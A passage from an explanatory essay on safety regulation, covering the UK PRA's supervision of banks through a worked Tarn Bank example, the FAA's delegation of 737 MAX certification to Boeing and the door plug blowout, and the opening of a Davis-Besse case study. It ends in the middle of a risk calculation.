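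The PRA then sorts banks by the harm their failure would do. It uses a numerical score to assign each bank a provisional category from 1 to 4, which supervisors check against what they know of the bank. They put Tarn in Category 2, for firms that could cause "some disruption" to the financial system, rather than Category 1, for those that could cause very significant disruption. The category determines roughly how much attention a bank gets. For credit unions in Category 4, software scans the figures they submit, and supervisors generally examine a credit union individually only when the software raises an alert.

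The risk assessment has eight further elements. The external context and the business model add to a bank's risk, and the other six can reduce it.

| Element | What supervisors ask | Tarn Bank |
|---|---|---|
| External context | What could go wrong in the economy or the sector? | Several rivals borrow from the same investors |
| Business risk | How does the bank make money, and will that last? | Profits depend on cheap short-term loans |
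| Management and governance | Does the board challenge executives? | Directors have never asked about day 31 |
| Risk management and controls | Can risk staff overrule the business? | The treasurer sets the funding limits and also monitors them |
| Capital | Could the bank absorb severe losses? | Yes |
| Liquidity | Could it pay its debts in a severe squeeze? | For 36 days |
| Operational resilience | Could it keep services going through a breakdown? | Yes |
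| Resolvability | Could it fail without serious disruption? | Yes, its deposit records are in order |

To fill in the last column, supervisors read the bank's regular returns, question its managers and directors, and sometimes visit to examine one subject. They also compare the bank with similar lenders, sometimes in a horizontal review, which examines the same question at several banks. Wholesale loans due within 90 days make up more than a fifth of Tarn's funding. If the usual figure at its peers were 8%, Tarn would stand out even though it had broken no rule.

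If supervisors doubt the figures, the PRA can commission a report from a "skilled person", usually a professional services firm, which might check whether Tarn records the due dates of its loans correctly. The PRA now does this more often than it used to and doesn't treat it as a sign of wrongdoing. Supervisors can rely too heavily on such reports, as the FSA's supervisors did at the Co-operative Bank.

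The PRA uses all this to judge how close the bank is to failure, and it expresses that judgment as a stage in its Proactive Intervention Framework.

| Stage | Risk to the bank's survival | What the PRA may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | Supervise as normal |
| 2 | Moderate | Demand more information, set a period for repairs, require a new recovery plan |
| 3 | Serious unless the bank acts | Require new managers or directors, limit dividends and bonuses, restrict growth, raise capital or liquidity requirements |
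| 4 | Imminent | Require larger measures at short notice, such as selling assets or the whole bank |
| 5 | The bank is failing or closing | Leave the Bank of England to manage the failure, with the deposit insurance scheme paying savers if necessary |

Tarn belongs in stage 2. Unlike the NRC's action matrix, the table lists possible responses without prescribing one. The stage does not depend on how much damage a failure would do, so a village credit union and a global bank can be in the same stage. The PRA does not routinely tell investors, or even the bank itself, which stage the bank is in, because the news could set off a run.

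### What the supervisor can demand

The supervisors take their assessment to an internal "periodic summary meeting", where they agree on a strategy for the bank. Senior staff make the major judgments, and risk specialists and independent advisers challenge them. The PRA then writes to the bank, setting out the risks that worry it most and the action it expects.

Tarn's letter might require the bank to be able to survive 90 days without new wholesale loans. It is £4 billion short of that. It could replace £2.5 billion of the loans due in days 31 to 90 with bonds lasting several years, which would cut the 90-day outflow to £3 billion. It could also use £1.5 billion of mortgage repayments to buy government bonds instead of making new mortgages, which would raise its liquid assets to £3 billion. If the interest rate on the longer bonds were 0.8 percentage points higher than on the loans they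 replace, Tarn would pay an extra £20 million a year. It would also earn less on the government bonds than on mortgages.

The directors would probably reply that Tarn passes both official ratios and could borrow from the Bank of England against its mortgages. But the PRA treats the ratios only as a starting point and expects banks not to rely on regulatory minimums. The Bank of England encourages banks to prepare to use its lending facilities and does not regard them only as a last resort, but a bank's own liquid assets should buy it time "without undue reliance" on central banks. A reasonable supervisor might therefore give Tarn some credit for mortgages it has already lodged with the Bank.

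The supervisors must also use judgment to choose the length of the test. The shortfall is £4 billion over 90 days but would be £1.75 billion over 60, and they have no formula for choosing the period. They can defend 90 days by pointing to past market closures and to Tarn's peers, but they cannot prove it is right.

The bank must name a senior manager responsible for each action in the letter. The PRA and the Financial Conduct Authority must approve such managers before they take up their posts, and the PRA may ask how failure to fix a problem would affect their pay. The PRA also tells the board when and how it will check the work. At RBS, by contrast, supervisors had often relied on the bank to decide how to fix a problem and to confirm that it had done so.

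If Tarn delays, the PRA can impose a formal requirement, such as a ban on dividends or on growth in lending until the bank can survive the 90 days. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, it can do so without showing that Tarn has broken a rule, if the bank is likely to fail the Threshold Conditions or if acting is desirable to advance one of the PRA's objectives, which include the safety and soundness of banks. When deciding whether to use these powers, the PRA considers how far it trusts the bank to act without compulsion, how close the bank is to failure and how much harm that failure would do. It will sometimes use them early rather than as a last resort.

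Penalties are harder to impose than restrictions. The FSA's lawyers looked for someone to penalise over RBS and found no case with a reasonable chance of success, because a bad commercial decision broke no rule unless it was clearly unreasonable at the time. The senior managers' regime has since required managers to take reasonable steps to prevent breaches in their own areas, but the PRA must still establish a breach to fine a bank, while it can restrict one based on a forecast.

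### Checks on the PRA's discretion

The Governor of the Bank of England chairs the Prudential Regulation Committee, which makes the key decisions about the largest firms. The Chancellor of the Exchequer appoints at least six of the committee's members, so people from outside the Bank take part in these decisions.

When the PRA imposes a requirement on its own initiative, the 2000 Act obliges it to give the bank written reasons. The bank may object to the PRA and may refer the decision to the Upper Tribunal, a court independent of the PRA. In a supervisory case like Tarn's, the tribunal can dismiss the challenge or send the decision back for the PRA to reconsider in light of the tribunal's findings, but it cannot itself replace 90 days with 60. The PRA can also make a requirement take effect immediately, without waiting for an appeal to be decided, if it reasonably considers this necessary.

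The letter that follows a summary meeting is not a formal requirement. A bank that wants a court to review a demand in it would normally have to refuse the demand until the PRA used its legal powers. Few banks with fragile funding would want that dispute. The PRA has to publish appropriate information about a requirement, although it can withhold it if publicity would be unfair or endanger the bank. So in practice, a bank's main chance to change a judgment is in discussion with its supervisors. The PRA promises to consider what banks tell it, but warns them not to treat the relationship "as a negotiation".

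Banks can challenge excessive demands before a tribunal, but savers and taxpayers have no similar way to challenge a supervisor who demands too little. Their main protection is the Financial Services Act 2012, which requires the PRA to investigate events that suggest it may have failed as a regulator and to report to the Treasury. Such an investigation normally comes after the damage. A bank's failure also does not automatically count as a failure of supervision, since Parliament has not asked the PRA to prevent every collapse.

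### The record since the crisis

The Co-operative Bank is still the best-documented test of the PRA's judgment-based supervision. The PRA's 2013 demand that the bank raise capital mostly proved sound, but Zelmer's review found that supervisors had been slow to examine the bank's refinancing risk, waiting until early 2012.

This delay fits poorly with the FSA's account of its own recovery. The FSA began reforming its supervision in April 2008 and introduced rolling in-depth reviews of the largest banks in 2010. By June 2011 its team supervising RBS had grown to 23 people. In December 2011 the FSA reported that "the vast majority of changes required have already been made". Yet the Co-operative Bank's supervisors were only then about to examine its most unusual risk properly.

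The most likely explanation is that the new staff and reviews went mainly to the biggest banks. That was a sensible use of limited staff, and the PRA's impact categories continue it, but they also mean a medium-sized bank can hide a problem for longer. Zelmer's evidence comes mostly from the FSA's last years, so it better shows how hard it is to change a supervisor's habits than how well the mature PRA works.

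Supervisors sometimes use their judgment to lower requirements. By February 2022 the PRA had reduced the extra capital it asked of 42 firms, because the standard method of measuring their risks was already cautious. This discretion may keep small banks from having to hold more capital than they need, but outsiders cannot easily tell a justified reduction from a lenient one.

Official praise is a poor guide to whether a supervisor's judgments are sound. In April 2007 the National Audit Office gave the FSA a favourable review, and a Treasury minister, Ed Balls, called the regulator "a world leader in a number of areas". Less than five months later, Northern Rock's savers were queuing to withdraw their money. In 2008 another review found that the FSA followed the government's principles of good regulation "to a high degree". Those principles mainly concerned keeping inspection proportionate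 and paperwork light, so a regulator could follow them and still overlook how a bank funded itself.

The PRA's successes are even harder to see. Suppose that over ten years it moved 20 banks to stage 3 and two of them failed. The public would know about the two failures. The PRA might have rescued the other 18, or they might have recovered without its help, but outsiders could not even count them because the stages are confidential. One part of a bank's capital requirement, the PRA buffer, is also confidential. Publishing the PRA's files would not settle whether it had rescued the banks, because the files cannot show what a bank would have done if its supervisors had left it alone. Economists who study supervisors' effect on bank risk therefore have to look for indirect comparisons.

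### Competitiveness and the two-year cycle

Before the crisis, politicians pressed the FSA to keep its supervision light so that London could compete with other financial centres. In 2005 the FSA's chairman reassured Prime Minister Tony Blair that the team supervising HSBC, one of the world's largest banks, had only six people. Only one of the 61 major topics that the FSA's directors discussed between January 2006 and July 2007 concerned whether banks were safe.

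The Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave the PRA a new secondary objective, to facilitate the British economy's international competitiveness and growth. Before that, the PRA only had to take such matters into account. Safety and soundness still come first, and the PRA argues that strong standards help growth by making crises rarer. According to the PRA's 2023 account of its approach, the new objective applies to making policies, codes and rules, not to judgments about a particular bank.

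The objective has nevertheless begun to affect how often supervisors review a bank. In January 2026 the Prudential Regulation Authority announced plans to hold periodic summary meetings every two years, as it already did for some firms. *UK Deposit Takers Supervision* (Gerken and Wallis, 2026), a letter to bank chief executives on the year's priorities, presents the longer cycle as one way to advance competitiveness and growth, according to the consultancy PwC. Larger firms began to move to it from 1 March (CMS, *PRA*, 2026). The regulator's business plan for 2026/27 extends the cycle to all firms and describes it as more efficient for both the regulator and firms. It also cuts about 140 staff this year and puts the savings towards better data and technology.

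A two-year gap is not reckless in itself, because the PRA's supervisors are supposed to keep watching a bank and updating its stage between meetings. The FSA planned the same interval for RBS, and Sants called three years inadequate for Northern Rock, but those were gaps between full assessments. If Tarn's treasurer began to rely on 60-day loans at a random moment, the next summary meeting would on average be a year away instead of six months. The supervisors could act sooner if they noticed the change in Tarn's returns and had time to pursue it, but with fewer staff and no meeting to prepare for, they may act more slowly.

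The PRA also has to show what it does for growth, and it has now published measures of its performance on this new objective for three years running. It has no comparable figure for the bank failures it has prevented. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model of an employee who neglects the unmeasured task could therefore apply to the supervisor as well as to the bank, although nobody has shown that the PRA has become more lenient as a result.

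## Letting the firm certify its own work: the FAA, Boeing and the 737 MAX

Nuclear resident inspectors and the PRA's supervisors work for the state, but most of the people who confirm that a new American airliner's design meets federal safety rules work for its manufacturer. The FAA authorises them to act on its behalf, an arrangement called delegation. The Boeing 737 MAX went through this process and entered service in May 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

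### Why the FAA delegates

Certifying the 737 MAX took almost five years from Boeing's application and produced many long documents. Checking a design like this takes specialists in many fields, and the manufacturer already employs them. Delegating checks to the manufacturer lets a regulator use their knowledge without hiring them. Most of the world's aviation authorities delegate, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR) was a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators that the FAA set up after the crashes.

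For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers at the manufacturers as its designees. Their employers paid them, but they answered to FAA staff for the work they did on the agency's behalf. In 2009 the FAA introduced the Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Under the ODA, the FAA authorises a company rather than a person, and the company appoints and manages the members of its own certification unit. The FAA wanted to standardise its oversight and reduce its workload, according to a 2024 audit report by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General (DOT OIG), *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues*.

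The ODA also affected whom an engineer with a doubt would call. An individual designee had a contact at the FAA, but a member of Boeing's unit first had to try to settle the question inside the unit. Boeing's guidelines let members contact FAA engineers directly only to clarify a method the FAA had already documented, and members then had to send the unit a summary of the conversation.

JATR counted about 1,500 people in Boeing's unit and 45 in the FAA office that oversaw it. Both totals cover all of Boeing's airliners, so the number of people in the unit who worked on the MAX was far below 1,500. But only 24 of the 45 FAA staff were engineers, six of them senior, and the office had just two technical staff for each Boeing model. These staff, some of whom had little certification experience, had to approve the work the FAA had kept for itself and check how the unit handled the rest.

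### How MCAS passed certification

The MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that automatically moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down. Boeing first designed it for tight turns at high speed, which airline pilots rarely fly. JATR later reviewed how this original version worked in normal operation and had no concerns.

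At an internal meeting in June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of an existing 737 function called speed trim, to avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. A Boeing employee authorised to represent the FAA agreed to the plan, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

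During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also handled unacceptably when close to a stall at low speed. It extended MCAS to low speeds, where control surfaces have less effect and so have to move further. A single activation could now move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees, compared with 0.6 degrees before. This meant MCAS could intervene strongly at the speeds of an ordinary climb after take-off.

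MCAS relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. The MAX has two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so one faulty sensor could activate it. Boeing had certified an alert to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. The alert did not work on most of the fleet, and Boeing kept delivering aircraft after learning this.

#### The hazard rating

Engineers rate each possible failure by the worst it could do, and the rating determines how unlikely the failure has to be. Boeing's safety assessment rated an MCAS failure "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". A hazardous failure may occur no more than about once in ten million flight hours. The assessment met this limit by combining two probabilities. If the aircraft spends only a thousandth of its time in the conditions where the failure would be hazardous, MCAS itself can fail as often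 as once in 10,000 hours:

1/1,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/10,000,000

JATR objected that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance on choosing which flight tests to run, and that the industry does not normally use it this way. Without that figure, MCAS would have had to be a thousand times more reliable. In both crashes a faulty sensor triggered MCAS soon after take-off, so the failure was deadly without a rare manoeuvre.

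The rating also depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds, one to recognise the problem and three to react. MCAS moves the stabiliser 0.27 degrees a second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. FAA guidance supported the four seconds, but JATR could find no research behind it. The three-second reaction time dated back to at least 1968, when crews watched their autopilots constantly. A NASA study of airline pilots had found much longer reaction times, even when the pilots expected the problem.

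Boeing had its own evidence against the assumption. One of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to MCAS in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic". In that time the stabiliser would move more than twice as far as in four seconds. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure notes that Boeing did not have to give the FAA this result and did not do so. The omission mattered because the FAA expects that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out MCAS's reliance on a single sensor.

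#### What the FAA delegated and what it knew

At the start of the project, the FAA let Boeing's unit accept about 40% of the certification plans, which set out how a company will prove that its design complies. The FAA delegated more of the plans as the work went on. It also delegated the safety documents for MCAS, which it had at first kept for itself.

Boeing's safety analysis reached the FAA only when the aircraft was almost ready for official flight tests, too late for the agency to influence the design. Even then the FAA received only a summary, and the detailed assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Boeing also did not update its certification plans to describe the low-speed version.

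The FAA relied on manufacturers to identify significant changes to an older design, and Boeing did not list MCAS among them. Gates (2021), in *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform*, reports that Boeing mentioned the extension of MCAS to low speeds in briefings to FAA staff but played it down. The FAA's test pilots knew about the extension in the summer of 2016 because they were flying the aircraft. Key certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots would need told the inspector general that they had not known about it, according to *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021), published by the trade publication AIN.

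Boeing described MCAS in its draft operating manual for pilots but left the description out of the final version, which the FAA did not have to approve. The FAA's training officials therefore lost one more chance to learn what the system did, and most pilots didn't know it existed. The FAA certified the aircraft on 8 March 2017.

### The two crashes

In October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a rebuilt sensor to a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. On the next flight the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to switch off electrical power to the stabiliser, which allowed them to land safely in Jakarta. The captain reported some of the warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention switching off the power.

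The following morning, 29 October, another crew took off in the same aircraft. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times as the pilots fought to raise it amid a confusing series of alarms. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November telling crews how to respond to a runaway stabiliser, and let the MAX continue flying. In January 2019 its engineers began asking Boeing detailed questions about MCAS. They concluded in a report that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the system from Boeing's safety assessment. FAA managers were still reviewing that report on 10 March, when an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. A sensor had failed shortly after take-off and MCAS had activated four times. The FAA grounded the MAX on 13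 March, after China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### What the inquiries blamed

JATR reported in October 2019, the House committee's Democratic staff in September 2020 and the inspector general in February 2021. All three concluded that the FAA had not understood MCAS when it certified the aircraft, but they gave different reasons for it.

The House committee accuses Boeing of a "culture of concealment". JATR gives a more mundane explanation. Many of the certification documents were revisions of papers for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered among them and went to FAA groups that had little contact with one another. Evidence supports both accounts. The 2013 plan shows that some Boeing staff wanted to limit scrutiny. But the FAA's test pilots knew about the low-speed version, and the engineers who needed that information did not get it. The FAA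 conceded in 2020 that it had communicated poorly, both internally and with Boeing.

JATR believes that better-informed FAA engineers would probably have demanded a special analysis, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way that rule-makers had not anticipated. The analysis would probably have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the elevator, which pilots normally use to raise or lower the nose. The panel made this judgment in hindsight, but its FAA members had not worked on the certification and so had no decisions of their own to defend.

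Weak guidance was another cause. The 737 dates from 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. Under the Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer that modifies an approved aircraft has to reassess only the parts it changes and those the changes affect, and it can sometimes use older standards. JATR found that this works for assessing separate changes, but not their combined effects or how pilots will cope with them. DOT OIG reached a similar conclusion in 2021 and still lists its recommendation to update the rule as open. The FAA might have missed the danger under this guidance even if it had delegated nothing.

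The inquiries also found that Boeing had pressured its unit members. JATR saw signs of this, and the FAA had already demanded corrective action after interviewing members. The inspector general documented cases in which Boeing managers pushed members for approval "without sufficient time to perform a review". Some members had conflicting duties because they helped finalise designs that they then assessed for the FAA. In 2016 a Boeing employee representing the FAA raised concerns within the company about repeated MCAS activation and faulty sensor readings, both of which later contributed to the crashes. Boeing did not make adequate changes in response, and the employee did not report the concerns to the FAA.

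The House committee goes furthest in blaming the FAA's leadership. It describes cases in which FAA specialists judged a Boeing design potentially unsafe and their managers overruled them at Boeing's request, and it calls the result regulatory capture. These cases concerned features other than MCAS, so they don't directly explain its approval. The committee also cites a draft survey of FAA safety staff. Of those who responded, 49% believed the agency would not address safety concerns, and 43% thought it delegated too much to industry.

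Pressure on unit members is a reason for the FAA to take work back from Boeing. But if FAA managers side with Boeing against their own engineers, taking work back achieves much less, because the same managers will make the final decisions.

### The defence of delegation

DOT OIG found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, and JATR found that they had applied the Changed Product Rule as written. JATR also concluded that extensive delegation does not make aircraft unsafe, provided the regulator stays involved. It had no complaint about the MAX's new wing controls or its certification for icy conditions.

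Delegation had also coincided with a very good safety record. By October 2019, American airlines had lost one passenger in an accident in more than ten years. Over five years, the world's airlines had averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights. This is good evidence that a regulator can delegate a great deal without frequent disasters. It is much weaker evidence about the ODA, because most of the airliners flying in that decade were types the FAA had approved before 2009, when individual designees still did the work. Better pilot training, maintenance and air traffic control also contributed to the record.

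Some of the blame for the crashes also lies outside certification. After the first crash, the FAA closed the Florida repair shop that had rebuilt the Lion Air sensor, because of poor records and doubts about its equipment and staff. Critics questioned the two airlines' maintenance and pilots, although both captains had flown Boeing 737s for more than 5,000 hours. But sensors fail and mechanics make mistakes everywhere, and certification is supposed to ensure that an aircraft can survive both. The House committee argues that the rules need fixing if an aircraft can comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

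### The 2020 law

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept the ODA but gave some decisions back to the government. The FAA may not delegate certification work on safety-critical design features until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will react. For MCAS, the FAA itself would have had to examine the four-second assumption.

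The law also restored part of the older system of designees. At companies that design large aircraft, the FAA must now approve unit members and give them FAA advisers to consult. Manufacturers must report allegations that managers have interfered with unit members. The FAA can also impose larger penalties. In 2021 Boeing paid $1.21 million, far less than the price of one airliner, to settle two cases that included allegations of undue pressure on its unit members, as HSToday reported.

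The FAA was slow to implement the reporting rules. It issued them in September 2022, and Boeing did not publish a manual with the required changes until June 2023. Boeing then began notifying the FAA of allegations within seven days instead of almost six months, but left out details the FAA needed to judge Boeing's investigations. Of 34 allegations DOT OIG reviewed, the FAA had closed 14, after an average of 335 days. The other 20 had been open for more than 454 days on average. At that pace, the FAA would probably settle a unit member's complaint about pressure to approve an aircraft long after the aircraft had been delivered. In February 2024 an expert panel required by the law found that Boeing's ODA "still allows opportunities for retaliation", according to a letter from Senator Maria Cantwell published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2025).

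### The door plug

On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX shortly after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Boeing had delivered the aircraft about two months earlier. The panel, known as a door plug, filled a space where some airlines have an emergency exit. Workers at Boeing's factory near Seattle had opened the plug to replace damaged rivets. A photograph taken after the repair shows the plug closed, with bolts missing from three visible places.

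This was a fault in building one aircraft, whereas MCAS was a fault in the design of every MAX. The FAA approves a design through a type certificate. Each new aircraft then needs an airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the design and is safe to fly. Boeing's unit used to issue these for the MAX, but FAA inspectors had issued every one since November 2019, including the Alaska aircraft's. Taking back this last check did not help with the missing bolts, a mistake made earlier on the production line. By the time of a final inspection, the cabin lining would normally hide the place where the bolts should have been.

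The FAA did inspect earlier stages of production. In its 2024 report, DOT OIG found that the agency had carried out more than 300 audits of Boeing and its suppliers in three years, when its policy required only 54. But the 737 and 787 together have more than 6,800 final assembly processes, and the FAA had no list of which ones it had already examined. Inspectors largely chose what to examine and tended to pick work they knew. They rarely inspected outside the weekday first shift, although Boeing did some tasks, such as pressurising aircraft, at quieter times.

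Nuclear inspectors also choose what to look at, but they have a risk model of the plant to guide them and must work some nights and weekends. The FAA's inspectors had no guidance on assessing risk inside a factory. They did not ask Boeing for its data on which work areas and shifts at the 787 plant produced the most faulty work.

They also tended to treat each fault as a separate case. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, inspectors recorded 107 violations concerning inspection and testing at the 737 factory and classified only three as systemic. One of the violations classified as isolated was in work instructions that Boeing used on every aircraft. The FAA did not make Boeing look for the root cause of an isolated fault, so Boeing could correct the other 104 one at a time without checking whether they had a common cause.

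### Returning the certificates to Boeing

The FAA took back Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates but never withdrew the company's ODA as a whole. It renewed the ODA for shorter periods than usual and then returned the authority to issue certificates in stages.

| Date | Decision or event |
|---|---|
| November 2019 | FAA takes over all airworthiness certificates for the 737 MAX |
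| February 2022 | FAA does the same for the 787, because of faults in production |
| May 2022 | FAA extends Boeing's ODA for three years instead of the usual five |
| August 2023 | FAA officials overseeing Boeing ask to return the certificates |
| January 2024 | Door plug blows out before senior officials have approved the request |
| June 2025 | FAA renews the ODA for another three years |
| September 2025 | Boeing and the FAA start issuing certificates in alternate weeks |
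| July 2026 | Boeing resumes issuing all certificates for the 737 MAX and 787 |

The August 2023 request rested on weak evidence. The official who drafted it had seen "steady improvement" in Boeing's aircraft. But DOT OIG analysed that official's own inspection data for the 737 and found that the average number of problems per inspection had risen by 0.091 a month from December 2020 to July 2023, or by nearly three in total. Part of the rise may be because inspectors got better at finding problems, but the data don't show improvement. The FAA had done only three inspections of the 787. The managers behind the request also did not know that another FAA group was investigating allegations of pressure on Boeing's unit members.

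The FAA told the auditors that it had criteria for returning delegated powers but could not produce them. It agreed to all 16 of their recommendations, including one to set specific, measurable criteria by 30 September 2025. Four days before that deadline, it announced that Boeing would again issue some of the certificates. In its statement, the FAA (2025) referred to a "thorough review" of production quality but named no criteria.

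Alternating weeks between Boeing's unit and the government's inspectors was a better test than the FAA had used before, because both groups checked aircraft from the same factories over the same months. If the unit had been more lenient, it should have reported fewer problems in its weeks. The FAA (2026) says the two groups' results were comparable over eight months, although its announcement gives no figures. However, Boeing knew which weeks were its own and that the FAA was comparing the results, so its managers had every reason not to pressure the unit. The pressure may be greater once the comparison has ended and Boeing is behind on deliveries.

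FAA managers had told the auditors that unit members are most likely to feel pressure during the final inspection, because Boeing can deliver the aircraft as soon as it has the certificate. When the unit did the inspections before 2019, Boeing could present an aircraft at any time and expect a quick answer. The FAA made Boeing book inspections in advance, which gave inspectors time to do them properly. Keeping that rule for the unit would be a small burden on Boeing.

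The FAA's main argument for letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates again is that FAA inspectors can now spend more time on earlier stages of production. The door plug failure supports this argument, since an inspector watching the rivet repair would have been far more likely to notice that the bolts were missing than one looking at the finished cabin. But the argument holds only if the inspectors move to the factory floor and get better at choosing what to watch.

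Meanwhile Boeing is building more aircraft. The FAA capped 737 MAX production at 38 a month after the blowout and had raised the limit to 47 by the summer of 2026 (Funk, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*, 2026). Boeing has also opened another 737 assembly line but must pass an FAA audit before delivering aircraft from it (Johnsson and Ostrower, *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle*, 2026). In November the inspector general began a new audit of how the FAA oversees manufacturers and their suppliers (Focal News, *FAA's Oversight of Boeing Under New Scrutiny as Inspector General Opens Audit*, 2026).

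### When delegation is still supervision

A regulator that delegates certification work has to decide for itself which work to keep, because if it examines only what the company calls significant, the company is in effect choosing its own supervision. Other aviation authorities publish criteria for this decision, typically how critical a feature is, how new it is and what has gone wrong with similar ones. JATR could not work out how Boeing and the FAA chose what to bring to the FAA's engineers. By the usual criteria, MCAS should have been brought to them, because it differed in important ways from an earlier MCAS on a Boeing tanker.

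The agency also has to revisit its decision to delegate when the design changes. The FAA might reasonably have delegated the first version of MCAS, which acted weakly and in rare conditions. The later version was a different system for safety purposes, and the FAA would have caught it under a rule that returned a system to the agency whenever its power increased. Instead, the work moved from the FAA to Boeing. That can be harmless if the agency has looked at a feature and found it routine. It is a bad sign if the agency has too few engineers to keep the work, as JATR suspected here.

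Who appoints the checkers also matters, including when AI companies choose their own auditors. An employee who can lose a promotion for delaying an aircraft needs someone outside the company to call, and needs an answer before the aircraft is delivered. A regulator learns more from how quickly it resolves complaints, and from whether the people who made them are still in their jobs a year later, than from the number it receives, which can be low even when there are problems.

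Finally, the regulator has to repeat some of the delegated work. Suppose a company's unit issues 1,000 approvals for a new aircraft and the agency redoes 50 of them, chosen at random. If 50 of the unit's approvals are wrong, the agency has a better than 90% chance of finding at least one. If only one is wrong, the chance is 5%. Random checks, like the alternating weeks, can therefore reveal a unit that has become lax. They would probably miss a single mistake like MCAS, so the agency's own engineers have to review every system whose failure could bring down an aircraft.

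## Acting on a warning in time: Davis-Besse and Silicon Valley Bank

Before the first 737 MAX crash, key FAA engineers did not know what MCAS could do. Supervisors can also fail to act on evidence they already have. NRC inspectors worked at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio while acid ate through the lid of its reactor. The Federal Reserve had recorded about 30 unresolved weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) in California by the time depositors withdrew more than $40 billion in one day in March 2023. Both agencies had the power to force a remedy but did not use it in time.

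### Rust in the filters, 1998 to 2001

The reactor vessel at Davis-Besse holds nuclear fuel in hot water under high pressure. Its lid, called the vessel head, is six inches of carbon steel with a thin stainless-steel lining. Metal tubes called nozzles pass through the lid. The water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If the water leaks and stays liquid, the acid can eat away carbon steel at up to four inches a year. The NRC had known since at least 1979 that boric acid corrodes reactor parts.

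According to GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), NRC inspectors saw several signs of a leak. The reactor's cooling system had an unexplained loss of at most about 0.06 gallons a minute until mid-1998, when the loss began rising to as much as 0.8 gallons. The plant's owner, FirstEnergy, repaired a faulty valve in 1999, but the loss settled at 0.15 to 0.25 gallons, still well above its earlier level. Staff had seldom needed to clean the building's air coolers before 1998, but they cleaned boric acid off them 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001. Filters on the radiation monitors, which normally lasted a month, clogged hundreds of times, and some contained rust.

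A FirstEnergy official later said that in 2000 they had shown one of the two resident inspectors photographs of rust-coloured acid on the vessel head. The inspector did not remember the photographs and told GAO that they would not have seemed significant at the time.

The NRC could have sent a corrosion specialist or made FirstEnergy find the source. It did neither, mainly because the unexplained loss was below the legal limit of one gallon a minute. FirstEnergy later estimated that the crack responsible for the damage leaked 0.025 gallons a minute, a fortieth of that limit.

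The residents told their regional office about conditions at the plant. But the manager whose staff oversaw the inspection of the vessel head in 2000 had not heard about the acid, and the region had no senior engineer assigned to the plant for much of that period. The NRC also considered FirstEnergy a good performer, so it spent less time on Davis-Besse than on plants with known problems. From 2000, the NRC's new rules kept minor matters out of inspection reports. The plant never received a rating worse than green, so the action matrix called for only routine inspections.

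### The seven-week compromise

In spring 2001, staff at the Oconee nuclear plant in South Carolina found cracks running around several of its reactor nozzles. A crack like this can break a nozzle off and leave a hole through which cooling water escapes. In August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked the owners of the most vulnerable reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why waiting would be safe. The inspection required a shutdown, and FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until 31 March 2002, when it already planned to shut the reactor down to replace fuel.

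| Date | What the NRC knew | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-September 2001 | Its staff thought the plant met only one of five safety principles | Asked FirstEnergy for more information |
| 21 November 2001 | All six other reactors by the same maker had cracked, leaking nozzles | Sent its commissioners a draft order to shut the plant by 31 December |
| End of November 2001 | FirstEnergy offered to shut down by 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling | Accepted the offer and dropped the order |
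| March 2002 | Acid had eaten a hole the size of a pineapple in the vessel head | Barred a restart without its approval |

The hole went through all six inches of carbon steel. Only the lining, three-sixteenths of an inch thick, still held back the water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. In 2004 the NRC estimated that the lining could have lasted 2 to 13 months beyond the actual shutdown on 16 February. FirstEnergy had preferred to shut down six weeks later, which would have left about two weeks to spare on the shortest estimate.

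The NRC based its decision partly on a calculation. It put the chance that a nozzle would break off at 1 in 50 a year, and the chance that the core would then suffer damage at 1 in 370:

1/50 × 1/370 = 1/18,500 a year

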